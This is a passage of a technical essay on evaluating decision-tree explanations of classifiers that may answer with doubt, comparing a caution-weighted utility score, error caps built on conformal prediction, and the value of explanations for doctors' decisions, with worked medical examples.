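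The formula is much more restrictive than the definition. No value of λ gives partial credit to both errors. A doctor who sets λ to 1, because an unnecessary test is only half as bad as a wrong treatment, must also treat a missed test as exactly as bad as a wrong treatment, since both score 0. The definition would allow 0.5 for the unnecessary test and 0.3 for the missed one, but no λ produces that pair. Labels that only partly overlap, such as "A or B" in place of "B or C", score 0 at every λ, the same as a contradiction.

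### Representativeness

The representativeness of a tree is its average utility over the data. If the classifier gives each case a plain label, the calculation is the one in the opening example. If it gives each case a mass function, as evidential clustering does, the average also runs over the labels that have some mass:

Representativeness = (1/N) × Σ over cases x, Σ over labels C, of U(T(x), C) × mₓ(C)

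Here N is the number of cases, T(x) is the tree's label for case x, and mₓ(C) is the mass that the clustering puts on label C for that case. When the clustering puts all of each case's mass on a single class and λ is 0, representativeness equals fidelity.

The gap between representativeness and 1, which Lopes de Souza and colleagues interpret as the cost of the explanation, overstates that cost when the masses are spread out. For a patient with masses of 0.55 on A, 0.25 on B and 0.20 on "A or B", no label can score more than 0.55 at λ = 0, so even a tree with a separate leaf for every patient would have the same gap. A fairer measure would compare the tree's score with the best score that any assignment of labels could reach on the same masses.

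### One region worked through

Suppose the patients in a region of the tree have the average masses just given: 0.55 on A, 0.25 on B and 0.20 on "A or B". The figures below use the definitions of Lopes de Souza and colleagues, but the calculation is not in their paper.

For any positive λ, the label A scores 0.55. It gets credit only from the mass on A, because it leaves out a class wherever the clustering gives B or "A or B". The label "A or B" gets full credit from the 0.20 on "A or B" and partial credit of 2^(−1/λ) from the other 0.80, so it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 2^(−1/λ).

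| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| +∞ | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Doubt overtakes A where 0.20 + 0.80 × 2^(−1/λ) = 0.55. This gives 2^(−1/λ) = 0.4375, so the region's label changes to doubt at a λ of about 0.84. At a λ of minus infinity, the scores of A and B are their plausibilities, 0.75 and 0.45. From λ = 0 upwards, the scores are their beliefs. A single-class label's score therefore includes all of the unassigned 0.20 at the bottom of the scale and none of it at the top.

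The same steps give the turning point for any masses:

| Mass on A | Mass on B | Mass on "A or B" | Doubt scores highest when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

The second and third regions have the same masses as the two patients who looked identical when each was described by a single probability of 0.65. Under this score, a user with λ = 1 gets the label A in the second region and a doubt label in the third. This result will appeal to anyone who thinks that a gap in the evidence is a better reason for doubt than mixed evidence.

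The score is a sum over cases, so it depends only on the average masses in a region. It therefore can't distinguish a region of ambiguous patients from one where the tree has grouped together mostly clear ones. In the first kind of region, every patient might have masses of 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.20 for "A or B". In the second, the classifier might label 55% of patients plainly A, 25% plainly B and 20% "A or B". Both regions turn to doubt at a weight of 0.84, so the weight doesn't separate doubt about the patient from the coarseness of the tree.

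### Two ways to count the cost of a region

Representativeness scores a finished tree. While an algorithm is still building the tree, most regions have no label yet, so it needs another way to score splits. IMM, which handles ordinary clusterings, counts the points that a split separates from their own centre. Such a point's own centre lies outside the region containing the point or, equivalently, none of the centres inside that region is its own. Once labels can earn partial credit, these two descriptions lead to different quantities, and Lopes de Souza and colleagues define evidential mistakeness in both ways.

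The first version counts forgone utility. For each case in the region, it adds up the expected utility of every label whose centre lies outside the region, since the case can no longer receive those labels. The second version counts average loss. For each case, it averages the expected losses of the labels whose centres lie inside the region.

They can differ. Suppose there are two classes, λ is 1, and ten patients lie between the centre for A and the centre for "A or B". The classifier labels six of them A and four "A or B". The first split can put all ten in a leaf labelled A, or it can put them in a region with the centres for "A or B" and B, where a later split can give them a leaf labelled "A or B".

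| | Leaf labelled A | Region with the centres for "A or B" and B | Leaf labelled "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone utility | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average loss | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Utility earned | 6 | not yet settled | 7 |

At the first split, the algorithm has to choose between the first two columns. Minimising forgone utility selects the second column, which keeps the ten patients on the doubt side, and they end up earning 7. Minimising average loss selects the first column, which puts them in the leaf labelled A, where they earn 6. The undecided region has a higher average loss because it still contains the centre for B, which suits none of these patients, even though the next split would remove that centre.

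For the finished leaves, however, in the first and third columns, both versions of mistakeness favour the doubt leaf by the same margin, 7 to 6 and 4 to 3. Lopes de Souza and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in general for trees with exactly one centre per leaf. For any case, the expected utilities of all the labels add up to a total that doesn't depend on the tree. A finished leaf earns one of those utilities, and forgone utility is the sum of the rest, so earned and forgone utility have a fixed sum, 13 in the example. Average loss in a finished leaf is calculated for a single label, so earned utility and loss add up to the number of cases, here 10. Each version of mistakeness therefore falls by exactly as much as earned utility rises, and all three measures rank finished trees in the same order.

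According to the paper, average loss penalises regions with several centres more heavily, so it suits optimistic explanations better, while forgone utility suits conservative ones. Part of the reason is that the centre of a doubt label is the average of its groups' centres, so on any single measurement some group's centre lies at least as far out. This means that, barring ties, the first leaf that a tree splits off on its own from the whole data set must belong to a single class. A measure that penalises undecided regions will move cases into that leaf early.

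The λ-evidential mistakeness uses forgone utility when λ is 0 or more and average loss when λ is negative, so crossing zero changes the measure as well as the utilities. Suppose the classifier had labelled four of the ten patients A and six "A or B". At λ = 0, the forgone utility is 6 in the leaf labelled A and 4 on the doubt side, so the ten patients stay on the doubt side. At λ = −0.01, the utilities are practically the same, but the average loss is 6 in the leaf labelled A and 7 on the doubt side, so the ten patients go into the leaf labelled A. A user who moved λ slightly below zero could therefore see a noticeable change in the tree even though their preferences had barely changed.

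### How IEMM builds the tree

Iterative Evidential Mistake Minimization (IEMM) takes as input the cases with their mass functions, a list of allowed labels, a centre for each label, and a value of λ. Like IMM, it splits regions until each contains a single centre, then gives each region its centre's label. At each step, it keeps the threshold with the lowest mistakeness, whereas IMM keeps the one with the fewest mistakes.

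IMM, as Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote it, discards points once a split separates them from their centres. IEMM keeps them. For an ordinary clustering with λ = 0, this doesn't affect the choice of split, because a point already separated from its centre adds one mistake to every later option. With partial credit, it can matter a lot. A patient who can no longer be given the label A may still earn partial credit from "A or B", so later splits should take that patient into account.

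The earlier clustering example, with group centres at 0 and 10 on a line and the centre for "1 or 2" at 5, is small enough to follow by hand. Put eight points at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with the masses that the evidential c-means formula gives them. At λ = 1, the lowest forgone utility comes from a cut between 2 and 3 or, by symmetry, between 7 and 8. Suppose the algorithm takes the cut on the left. The left side then contains only the centre at 0 and becomes a leaf for group 1. The right side contains the centres at 5 and 10, and the next cut falls between 7 and 8. Repeating this for other weights gives the following trees:

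| λ | Leaf "1" | Leaf "1 or 2" | Leaf "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no points | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 0 or 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| +∞ | no points | all eight | no points |

The doubt region grows as λ rises, as the method intends. At λ = 2, however, the point at 2 gets a doubt label and its mirror image at 8 doesn't, even though the data are perfectly symmetrical. At the first split, putting point 2 in the leaf for group 1 would rule out the labels "1 or 2" and "2". IEMM adds their expected utilities, 0.76 and 0.05, and the sum exceeds the 0.78 expected from "1", but the point could receive only one of those two labels. At the second split, IEMM compares only "2" with "1 or 2" for point 8, and it makes the right choice. The loss here is only about 0.02 for a single point, but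 it shows that IEMM may miss the most representative tree, because it never revisits a split.

### Running time and the limit of one leaf per label

The running time of IMM is proportional to k × d × n × log n, for k groups, d measurements and n cases. For IEMM, the factor k becomes K², where K is the number of allowed labels, because the algorithm compares every label with every other. With three groups and all seven possible labels, K² is 49. With ten groups and all 1,023 labels, it is more than a million, but allowing only the ten individual groups and the set of all groups reduces it to 121. Lopes de Souza and colleagues expect the number of labels to be modest in practice, and a tree with 1,023 leaves would be too large for a reader to use.

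Like IMM, IEMM produces exactly one leaf per label. This keeps the trees short, with at most K − 1 questions on any path, but Lopes de Souza and colleagues acknowledge that it can make an explanation too rigid for complicated data. Each label gets a single box, so if patients with very low blood pressure and patients with very high blood pressure are both doubtful cases, the box can't cover both groups without also covering everyone in between. A label that applies to hardly any patients still gets its own leaf.

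An averaged centre can also fall on or near another group's centre. If groups 1, 2 and 3 have centres at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the averaged centre for "1 or 3" is also at 5, so no threshold can separate that label from "2". Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near ties aren't, and they would confine one of the labels to a very small part of the input space.

IEMM labels each leaf by the centre it contains, without checking whether another label would score higher there. The calculation for masses of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 therefore shows which label scores highest in that region, but IEMM may print a different one. Changing λ only moves the boundaries. An analyst could relabel each finished leaf with its highest-scoring label. This could only raise representativeness, but two leaves might then share a label, or a label might have no leaf.

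The utility function and representativeness can be used with any classifier that gives doubt labels, but IEMM also requires a centre for every label. Clustering algorithms such as evidential c-means produce these centres. For a classifier that someone else has trained, the analyst would have to construct them, for instance by averaging the cases that received each label, and the tree would also depend on how they were constructed.

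### Who chooses λ, and how

Users of the released Python package set λ with a single argument, and the introductory example uses 1 (*IEMM*, PyPI). Lopes de Souza and colleagues assume that the user knows the field, understands the consequences of each decision and knows how much risk is acceptable. In medicine, they mean doctors, not patients. *Personalized Activity Profiling in Post-Stroke Care via Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2026) describes their own application. They recorded the arm movements of stroke patients with sensors on both wrists and cut the recordings into five-minute windows. In one version of the method, they grouped the windows with evidential c-means and explained the groups with an IEMM tree. A therapist who plans a patient's exercises from such a tree is such a user and can probably say whether a needless "uncertain" is worse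 than a false "active", but turning that judgment into a λ of 0.8 or 1.6 is harder.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose to infer a similar number from the user's choices. Suppose that in 100 cases, one classifier names the right class 80 times, while another names it 65 times and gives a pair containing the right class 20 times. A user who values such a pair at 0.75 of a single right answer will find the classifiers equally good, since 65 + 20 × 0.75 = 80. If the user prefers the second classifier, they must value a pair at more than 0.75. The procedure shows the user a few real cases on which two classifiers differ and asks which classifier they prefer. It selects the cases so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining values, and then repeats.

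In tests on six datasets with a simulated user, each comparison took 4 to 12 cases, and five rounds took 32 to 42 in total. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a doctor, though the researchers have not yet tried the procedure on people.

The procedure would also need changes before it could set λ. It covers only values of 0.5 or more for a pair, which correspond to a λ of 1 or more. This restriction doesn't matter for a classifier that outputs ordinary probabilities, because a pair worth less than 0.5 can never be the best answer. With mass functions, such a pair can be the best answer, as the region that turns to doubt at 0.84 shows. The procedure also concerns how good an answer is compared with the truth, whereas λ concerns how well a tree's label represents the classifier's. Finally, the procedure cannot find a negative λ.

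### What a single price permits

Even a user who knows the right λ may not get the protection that the word "caution" suggests. With two classes and λ = 1, the penalty is 1 for a contradiction and 0.5 for a needless doubt label, so a tree with ten contradictions scores higher than a tree with 21 needless doubt labels. At λ = 4, the penalty for needless doubt falls to about 0.16, and it takes 63 such labels to outweigh the ten contradictions. Raising λ increases the relative penalty for contradictions, but no finite value limits how many the best-scoring tree may contain, so a hospital that can accept at most one wrong treatment in a thousand patients can't guarantee that limit by choosing a finite λ. At plus infinity, a useless tree that gives everyone a doubt label gets a perfect score.

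## Third view: serious errors should be capped, not priced

On the third view, a hospital should set the highest error rate it can tolerate, such as one wrong treatment in a thousand patients, instead of a caution weight, because no finite weight guarantees that limit. The system then answers "low or high" as often as it must to stay below the limit.

A rate is often easier to state than a utility. A doctor may not know whether a needless answer of "low or high" deserves 0.5 or 0.7 of the credit for an exact match, but can usually say how many missed cases in a thousand would be too many. Anyone can also check a rate by counting errors, while no data can show that a utility of 0.7 was wrong. Some methods can also guarantee the rate before the system is used.

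### How much doubt a lower error rate takes

*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) illustrates the idea with two overlapping normal distributions. Suppose low-risk and high-risk patients are equally common, and their test results are centred on 0 and 2 respectively, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The best classifier calls a patient high risk when the result is above 1, and it is wrong 15.9% of the time. More data wouldn't lower that rate, because the two groups overlap. But if the classifier may leave some patients undecided, it can reduce the error rate among the rest to 5%, or to any other level.

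Ndaoud and colleagues prove that the best patients to leave undecided are those whose more likely class has a probability below some threshold. For the two normal distributions, one can calculate how many patients that is:

| Error rate among decided patients | Patients left undecided | Loss for doubt that gives the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | none | 0.5 or more |
| 10% | 19% | 0.31 |
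| 5% | 43% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 81% | 0.02 |

The last column uses the earlier scale, on which a wrong answer has a loss of 1. A user who sets the loss for doubt at 0.14 gets the same classifier as a user who caps the error rate at 5%. In this simple setting, setting a loss for doubt and capping the error rate therefore offer the same range of classifiers, but they differ when the patients change. If the two groups become harder to tell apart, the error rate rises under a fixed loss, while under a cap it stays the same and the classifier answers "doubt" more often.

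Capping errors doesn't always leave this many cases undecided. Ndaoud and colleagues show that, for two normal distributions and very strict error targets, the undecided share shrinks towards zero if the distance between the centres is more than half what would be needed to meet the target with no undecided cases.

### Conformal prediction sets

The calculation above assumes that the distributions are known, but they rarely are. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, works without that knowledge. It turns the output of almost any classifier into a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate.

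Suppose a classifier gives each patient a probability of pneumonia, bronchitis and a blood clot in the lung, and the hospital accepts that the set may miss the true diagnosis in 20% of cases. The most common version of the method has five steps:

1. Take some calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use for training. Here there are nine.
2. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
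3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
4. Add 1 to the number of cases, multiply by the required rate, and round up if necessary. This gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, is the threshold.
5. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

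| New patient | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Clot | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | pneumonia |
| Ben | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | pneumonia or bronchitis |
| Carl | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | any of the three |

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If a new patient resembles the nine calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, but the sets are then larger.

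Here, "resembles" means that the ten patients are exchangeable, that is, every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This fails if the hospital calibrates on last year's patients and a new virus then arrives, or if it uses the system at a clinic with older patients.

Strict limits also require a lot of data. If the hospital tolerates only 10% misses, the threshold rises to 0.90, and the sets for Anna, Ben and Carl each include all three diagnoses. At 5%, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so every set has to include all three diagnoses. A useful guarantee at 5% requires at least 19 calibration cases, and one at one miss in a thousand requires at least 999.

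### From a set to an action

A prediction set doesn't tell a doctor what to do. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out which action a risk-averse user should choose. They assume a table of utilities, one for each action in each condition, and a tolerated failure rate α. For each patient x, the system picks an action a(x) and states a floor ν(x), a utility that the action should reach. The goal is to make the average floor as high as possible while the floors hold for at least a share 1 − α of patients:

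maximise E[ν(X)] subject to Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

In finance, this kind of floor is called value at risk. Unlike expected utility, it does not depend on how bad the results are in the remaining share α.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the right tool for this goal. If a doctor knows only the set and its coverage rate, and α is below one half, the best protection against an unfavourable distribution of patients is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst utility within the set is highest. They also prove that working through sets loses nothing, even compared with knowing every probability. The best possible policy gives each patient an action and a floor. The set of all conditions in which that action reaches its floor contains the true condition whenever the floor holds, so it has the required coverage, and maximin applied to it guarantees a floor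 at least as high. Conversely, maximin applied to any set with coverage 1 − α gives valid floors, because a floor can fail only when the set misses the true condition.

The proof also shows that the best set depends on the utilities as well as the probabilities. The main experiment in the paper used these utilities for patients with a chest X-ray:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
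|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose half the patients have an 80% chance of being normal, the other half have a 90% chance, and the error limit α is 5%. More tests have a utility of at least 4 whatever the condition, while taking no action has a utility of 10 for a normal patient and at most 1 for anyone else. Because the limit applies to the average over patients, the optimal sets can place the permitted errors where they raise utility most. The best plan orders tests for the 80% group, with a set that contains all four conditions, and takes no action for the 90% group, with a set that contains only "normal". These sets miss the true condition for nobody in the 80% group and for 10% of the 90% group, which is 5% overall, and the average floor is 7. If the limit applied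 to each patient separately, everyone would need tests, and the average floor would be 4.

The practical algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), estimates these sets from a classifier's probabilities. It then uses calibration cases to adjust one number, which sets the trade-off between coverage and utility, so that the coverage guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poor.

In the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with a rule that recalibrates the probabilities and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. That rule had the best average utility, but it took no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. RAC with α at 2% reduced this to below 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, RAC with α at 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user disliked, and its average utility was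 15% lower. RAC also had higher average utility than three standard conformal methods combined with maximin.

A defender of weighting errors by utility can reply that the table is at fault. With its utilities, if a patient either is normal or has COVID-19, taking no action has higher expected utility than ordering more tests until the chance of COVID-19 reaches 43%. Few doctors would accept that threshold, so the table probably penalises a missed case too lightly. Kiyani and colleagues drew it up with AI assistance. RAC needs the table as well as the rate, so users must still state their utilities, which Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

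### When the permitted errors are disasters

A 5% limit treats a set that misses a mild infection and a set that misses a fatal one as the same error. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the sets but replace the goal. They minimise expected loss, which includes the losses in the share α that value at risk leaves out. Since the true distribution is unknown, they assume the worst one that the coverage guarantee allows. For a given action, the worst-case expected loss is then

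worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside the set)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Without it, the rule would be maximin.

Suppose a patient's set contains only "normal", taking no action on a case of COVID-19 has a loss of 100, and testing a healthy patient has a loss of 6. Maximin leads to no action at any α, because taking no action has zero loss inside the set. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, taking no action has a loss of 5 when α is 5% and 10 when α is 10%. Testing has a loss of 6 at both levels, because its losses outside the set are below 6. The rule therefore leads to no action at 5% and testing at 10%.

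Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with their own algorithm. With the original table's losses, it did about as well as RAC, with a slightly higher average loss and fewer critical mistakes. They then multiplied the losses for serious mistakes by ten. RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while the new algorithm kept its average loss stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Their proof assumes that the set has the required coverage for every kind of patient, which is generally impossible to guarantee from data when measurements are continuous. In practice they use sets that have the required coverage on average, so the case for using the rule with those sets rests on the experiments.

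If rare errors can be disastrous, a cap isn't enough. Somebody also has to say how bad the permitted errors are, which brings back the weighting that the cap was meant to replace.

### A separate limit for each class

A tree can also meet a single limit for all patients while missing every patient the model flagged. In the kidney-stone study, a tree that labels everyone "no blockage" would do this under an overall limit of 10%.

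Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, set a separate error limit for each of two classes. Their method learns one region of the input space for "low" and another for "high". The "low" region may leave out at most a set share of the truly low-risk patients, and the "high" region has its own limit for truly high-risk patients. A patient in only one region gets that region's label, and a patient in both is undecided. The method makes the overlap as small as the two limits allow.

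In the example with two normal distributions, limits of 5% for each class leave 31% of patients undecided. If missing a high-risk patient is worse than a false alarm, the hospital could choose limits of 1% for missed high-risk patients and 10% for false alarms, which leave 38% undecided. It does not have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient.

Kalan and colleagues compared their method with Lei's 2014 method, with both limits at 5%. The figures below are averages over ten runs for neural networks trained with the better of Kalan and colleagues' two formulations.

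| Data | Undecided, Lei's method | Undecided, new method | Errors in the two classes, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal disorders | 35% | 26% | 4.7% and 5.4% |
| Telescope signals | 60% | 43% | 4.2% and 4.9% |
| Speech sounds | 56% | 45% | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Motor faults | 28% | 2% | 4.4% and 5.4% |

Several of the error rates are slightly above 5%. Kalan and colleagues prove that some slack is unavoidable for a method that doesn't use chance. In the worst case, staying strictly below the limits can leave every patient undecided, even though a rule that exactly meets the limits would leave nobody undecided. The slack needed shrinks as the number of cases in the class grows. The spinal data has only 310 patients, and the error rate for the pathological class varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. A hospital with that little data should therefore treat 5% as a target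 rather than a guarantee.

### What a guaranteed rate leaves open

The capped error rate may not be the one the user has in mind, because it is a share of all patients, including those left undecided. With 5% limits for each class in the two-normals example, 5% of all patients get a wrong label. The 31% who are undecided can't be among them, so the error rate among patients told "low" or "high" is 7.3%. *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) argues that prediction sets have lost ground to plain probabilities mainly because people find the sets and their error levels hard to interpret. It proposes classifiers that may decline to answer and guarantee the accuracy or precision of the answers they do give.

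*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests that kind of limit on models that return a score between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a message is harmful. The system lets a message through only if its score is low enough, and blocks it when in doubt. The limit caps the share of harmful messages among those let through. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 0.05 would keep that share below 5%. Across six datasets and several limits, cut-offs chosen this way let the share exceed the limit in about half of the settings.

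Messoudi and Mansar's preferred method accepts a cut-off only if the calibration cases below it contain fewer errors than would be likely if the true error rate exceeded the limit. For a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 cases without an error are enough. With this method, the error rate exceeded the limit in 7.8% of settings. The comparison favours capping serious errors over weighting them, because a user who minimises expected loss has to trust the same scores and gets no warning when those scores are wrong.

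Subgroups are a harder problem. In the worked example for RAC, the sets met the 5% limit overall by missing 10% of one group and nobody in the other. Every ill patient in the 90% group went untreated. Any average guarantee allows this, but a method that places its errors where they add the most utility will concentrate them in such groups. The usual remedy is to name the groups in advance and require the limit to hold in each. Kiyani and colleagues say their theory extends to this case. If the hospital calibrates each group separately, though, a limit of one miss in a thousand requires at least 999 calibration cases per group, and patients in a group that nobody named can still do badly.

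Finally, a cap doesn't account for the harm caused by the doubt it creates. In the two-normals example, reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% raises the undecided share from 43% to 81%. If the hospital's specialists can see only a fifth of its patients, most of the undecided patients will wait, and some will come to harm that the error rate doesn't include. Kalan and colleagues make the doubt as small as the limits allow, but it may still be too much. Kiyani and colleagues suggest plotting the results for many values of α and choosing from the plots. This is sensible, but a user who relaxes a limit after seeing how much doubt it causes is trading errors against doubt, as they would with a price. The case for a cap is strongest when someone else, such as a regulator, sets the limit and the user can't relax it.

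### What a cap on an explanation's errors would require

Most of these methods compare a prediction with the truth. A surrogate tree's predictions are compared with the classifier's labels instead, which are easier to get. True diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect, but an analyst can run the classifier on every patient record the hospital has.

For a finished tree, 300 randomly drawn patients without a mismatch supported a limit of about 1%, so a limit of one contradiction in a thousand takes about 3,000 records without a mismatch. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives a similar bound that applies before the tree is built. The number of records needed is inversely proportional to the tolerated rate of disagreement and grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees the analyst might choose from. For images, *Learning Conformal Explainers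 for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses conformal prediction to let the user set the fidelity of an explanation. An explanation here is a part of the image that is enough to preserve the classifier's prediction.

An average over the whole tree can hide a bad leaf. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) give each leaf its own estimate. They fit a tree to a neural network's labels, then use held-out cases, also labelled by the network, to calculate an interval for each leaf's fidelity, the probability that the network agrees with it. In one example, the network used ten chemical properties to predict whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme. Some leaves had high fidelity and narrow intervals, and others had low fidelity or wide intervals, so a chemist could see which parts of the explanation to trust. They report each leaf's fidelity but don't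 cap how often a leaf can disagree with the network, though they cite earlier work that does guarantee fidelity.

A cap on serious errors would add a lot of doubt to a small tree. Take a tree with five leaves of 100 patients each, and a classifier that always answers either "low" or "high". Suppose the leaves contradict the classifier on 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 patients, so that fidelity is 80%, about what the heart-failure trees achieved. To bring contradictions below 5% overall, or 25 patients, the analyst has to relabel three of the five leaves "low or high". The reader then learns nothing from the explanation about 60% of the patients, although the classifier gave a definite answer for each of them. Adding questions would reduce the doubt but make the tree harder to read.

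There is also a limit to what any number of records can show. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can give identical predictions on all the cases used for certification and still work differently. In their proof, one model ignores a feature that the other weights heavily, but the feature is zero in every certification case. The models' predictions differ only when the feature is nonzero in use. By "explanation" they mean a map of how strongly each input affects the output, but the result matters for trees too. A tree that passes the test on 3,000 records passes it for both models, and it may be badly wrong about one of them once the patients change. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that ruling this out in advance requires access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital that bought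 its classifier may not have.

A hospital could also combine a cap with a utility function. Among the trees that contradict the classifier on at most one patient in a thousand, it could choose the one with the highest representativeness. The cap would stop a tree from making up for wrong treatments by avoiding unnecessary tests, which no finite λ can do. The utility function would then only have to weigh the milder errors of needless doubt and needless commitment against each other, which requires the general definition rather than the λ formula.

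## Fourth view: an explanation is worth the decisions it improves

On the fourth view, an explanation is worth the improvement it makes to decisions. Fidelity, representativeness and a cap on contradictions all score a tree by its labels, but a doctor reads the tree to decide what to do, and two labels that lead to the same treatment have the same result for the patient. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) turns this view into quantities that researchers can estimate, partly because explanations often fail to help. It cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results on people working with AI, in which adding an explanation did not significantly improve decisions.

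### Two trees with the same fidelity

Suppose a classifier labels the risk of 60 out of 100 patients "low", 20 "high" and 20 "low or high". All the "low" and "high" labels are correct, and half of the patients labelled "low or high" are high risk. A doctor can send a patient home, treat the patient, or order a second test that shows the patient's true risk. The right action has a utility of 1, the wrong action 0, and a test followed by the right action 0.85.

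A firm tree labels the 20 doubtful patients "low" and otherwise copies the classifier. A cautious tree keeps the label "low or high" for those 20 patients, but also gives it to 20 patients whom the classifier labels "low". Both trees have a fidelity of 80%. In the following table, the doctor knows how many patients with each label are high risk and chooses the best action for each label.

| What the doctor can see | Sent home | Treated | Tested | Average utility |
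|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.85 |
| Firm tree | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cautious tree | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.94 |
| Classifier's own labels | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.97 |

The firm tree leads the doctor to send ten high-risk patients home, while the cautious tree marks them and 30 others for a second test. Compared with having no labels, the firm tree raises average utility by 0.05 and the cautious tree by 0.09. Without the second test, the doctor would send all 40 doubtful patients home, and both trees would give the same average utility, 0.90.

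A doctor who knows what the labels mean can always read the cautious tree's "low or high" as "low", which reproduces the firm tree. For that doctor, the cautious tree is therefore never worse than the firm tree, whatever the utilities are. Yet the firm tree scores higher with any negative caution weight. At λ = −1, the firm tree's representativeness is 0.90, and the cautious tree's is 0.80.

A doctor who takes labels at face value, however, tests everyone labelled "low or high", even when the test is hardly worth it. If the utility of testing is below 0.75, this doctor does better with the firm tree.

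### A score for labels is a stand-in

The utilities of the actions also show how much each kind of mistake should cost. Suppose the doctor takes labels at face value and testing again has a utility of 0.85. Needless doubt costs 0.15, because the doctor tests a patient who could have gone home. Needless commitment costs 0.35, because sending home a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain has an average utility of 0.50, compared with 0.85 for testing again. A contradiction costs 1.

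A utility function over labels can use these numbers, giving 0.85 to needless doubt, 0.65 to needless commitment and 0 to a contradiction. The firm tree then has a representativeness of 0.93 and the cautious tree 0.97. Each tree's shortfall from 1 equals what it loses compared with the classifier's own labels. No value of λ produces this function, because it gives both milder mistakes a score above 0.

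This exact agreement depends on the classifier. Suppose 90% of the doubtful patients were low risk. Sending them home would then have a utility of 0.90, so a tree that removed the doubt would lead to better decisions than the classifier's own labels would. A utility function over labels can't score that tree above an exact match, which already gets the maximum of 1.

A hospital that knows its patients' true conditions can test how well its label score stands in for utility. It can build trees with several caution weights, calculate the average utility of the actions each tree leads to, and check whether representativeness ranks the trees in the same order.

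An auditor also has a decision to make, such as whether to approve the classifier. The unknown state is then whether the classifier is sound, and a tree that omits the classifier's errors is worth little for that decision. This view can therefore answer an auditor who objects that an explanation should show what the classifier does, errors included.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define their quantities using an ideal agent that knows how often each piece of evidence occurs with each state and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

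- **Theoretic value:** the ideal agent's average utility with all the evidence about each case, minus its average utility with no evidence. No one can gain more than this from better use of the evidence, unless they start out doing worse than the best fixed action.
- **Human-complementary value:** the ideal agent's average utility with all the evidence, minus its average utility when it sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. This is the part that people's own decisions do not already capture.
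- **Behavioural value:** people's average utility with the explanation, minus their average utility without it, as measured in an experiment. It can be negative.

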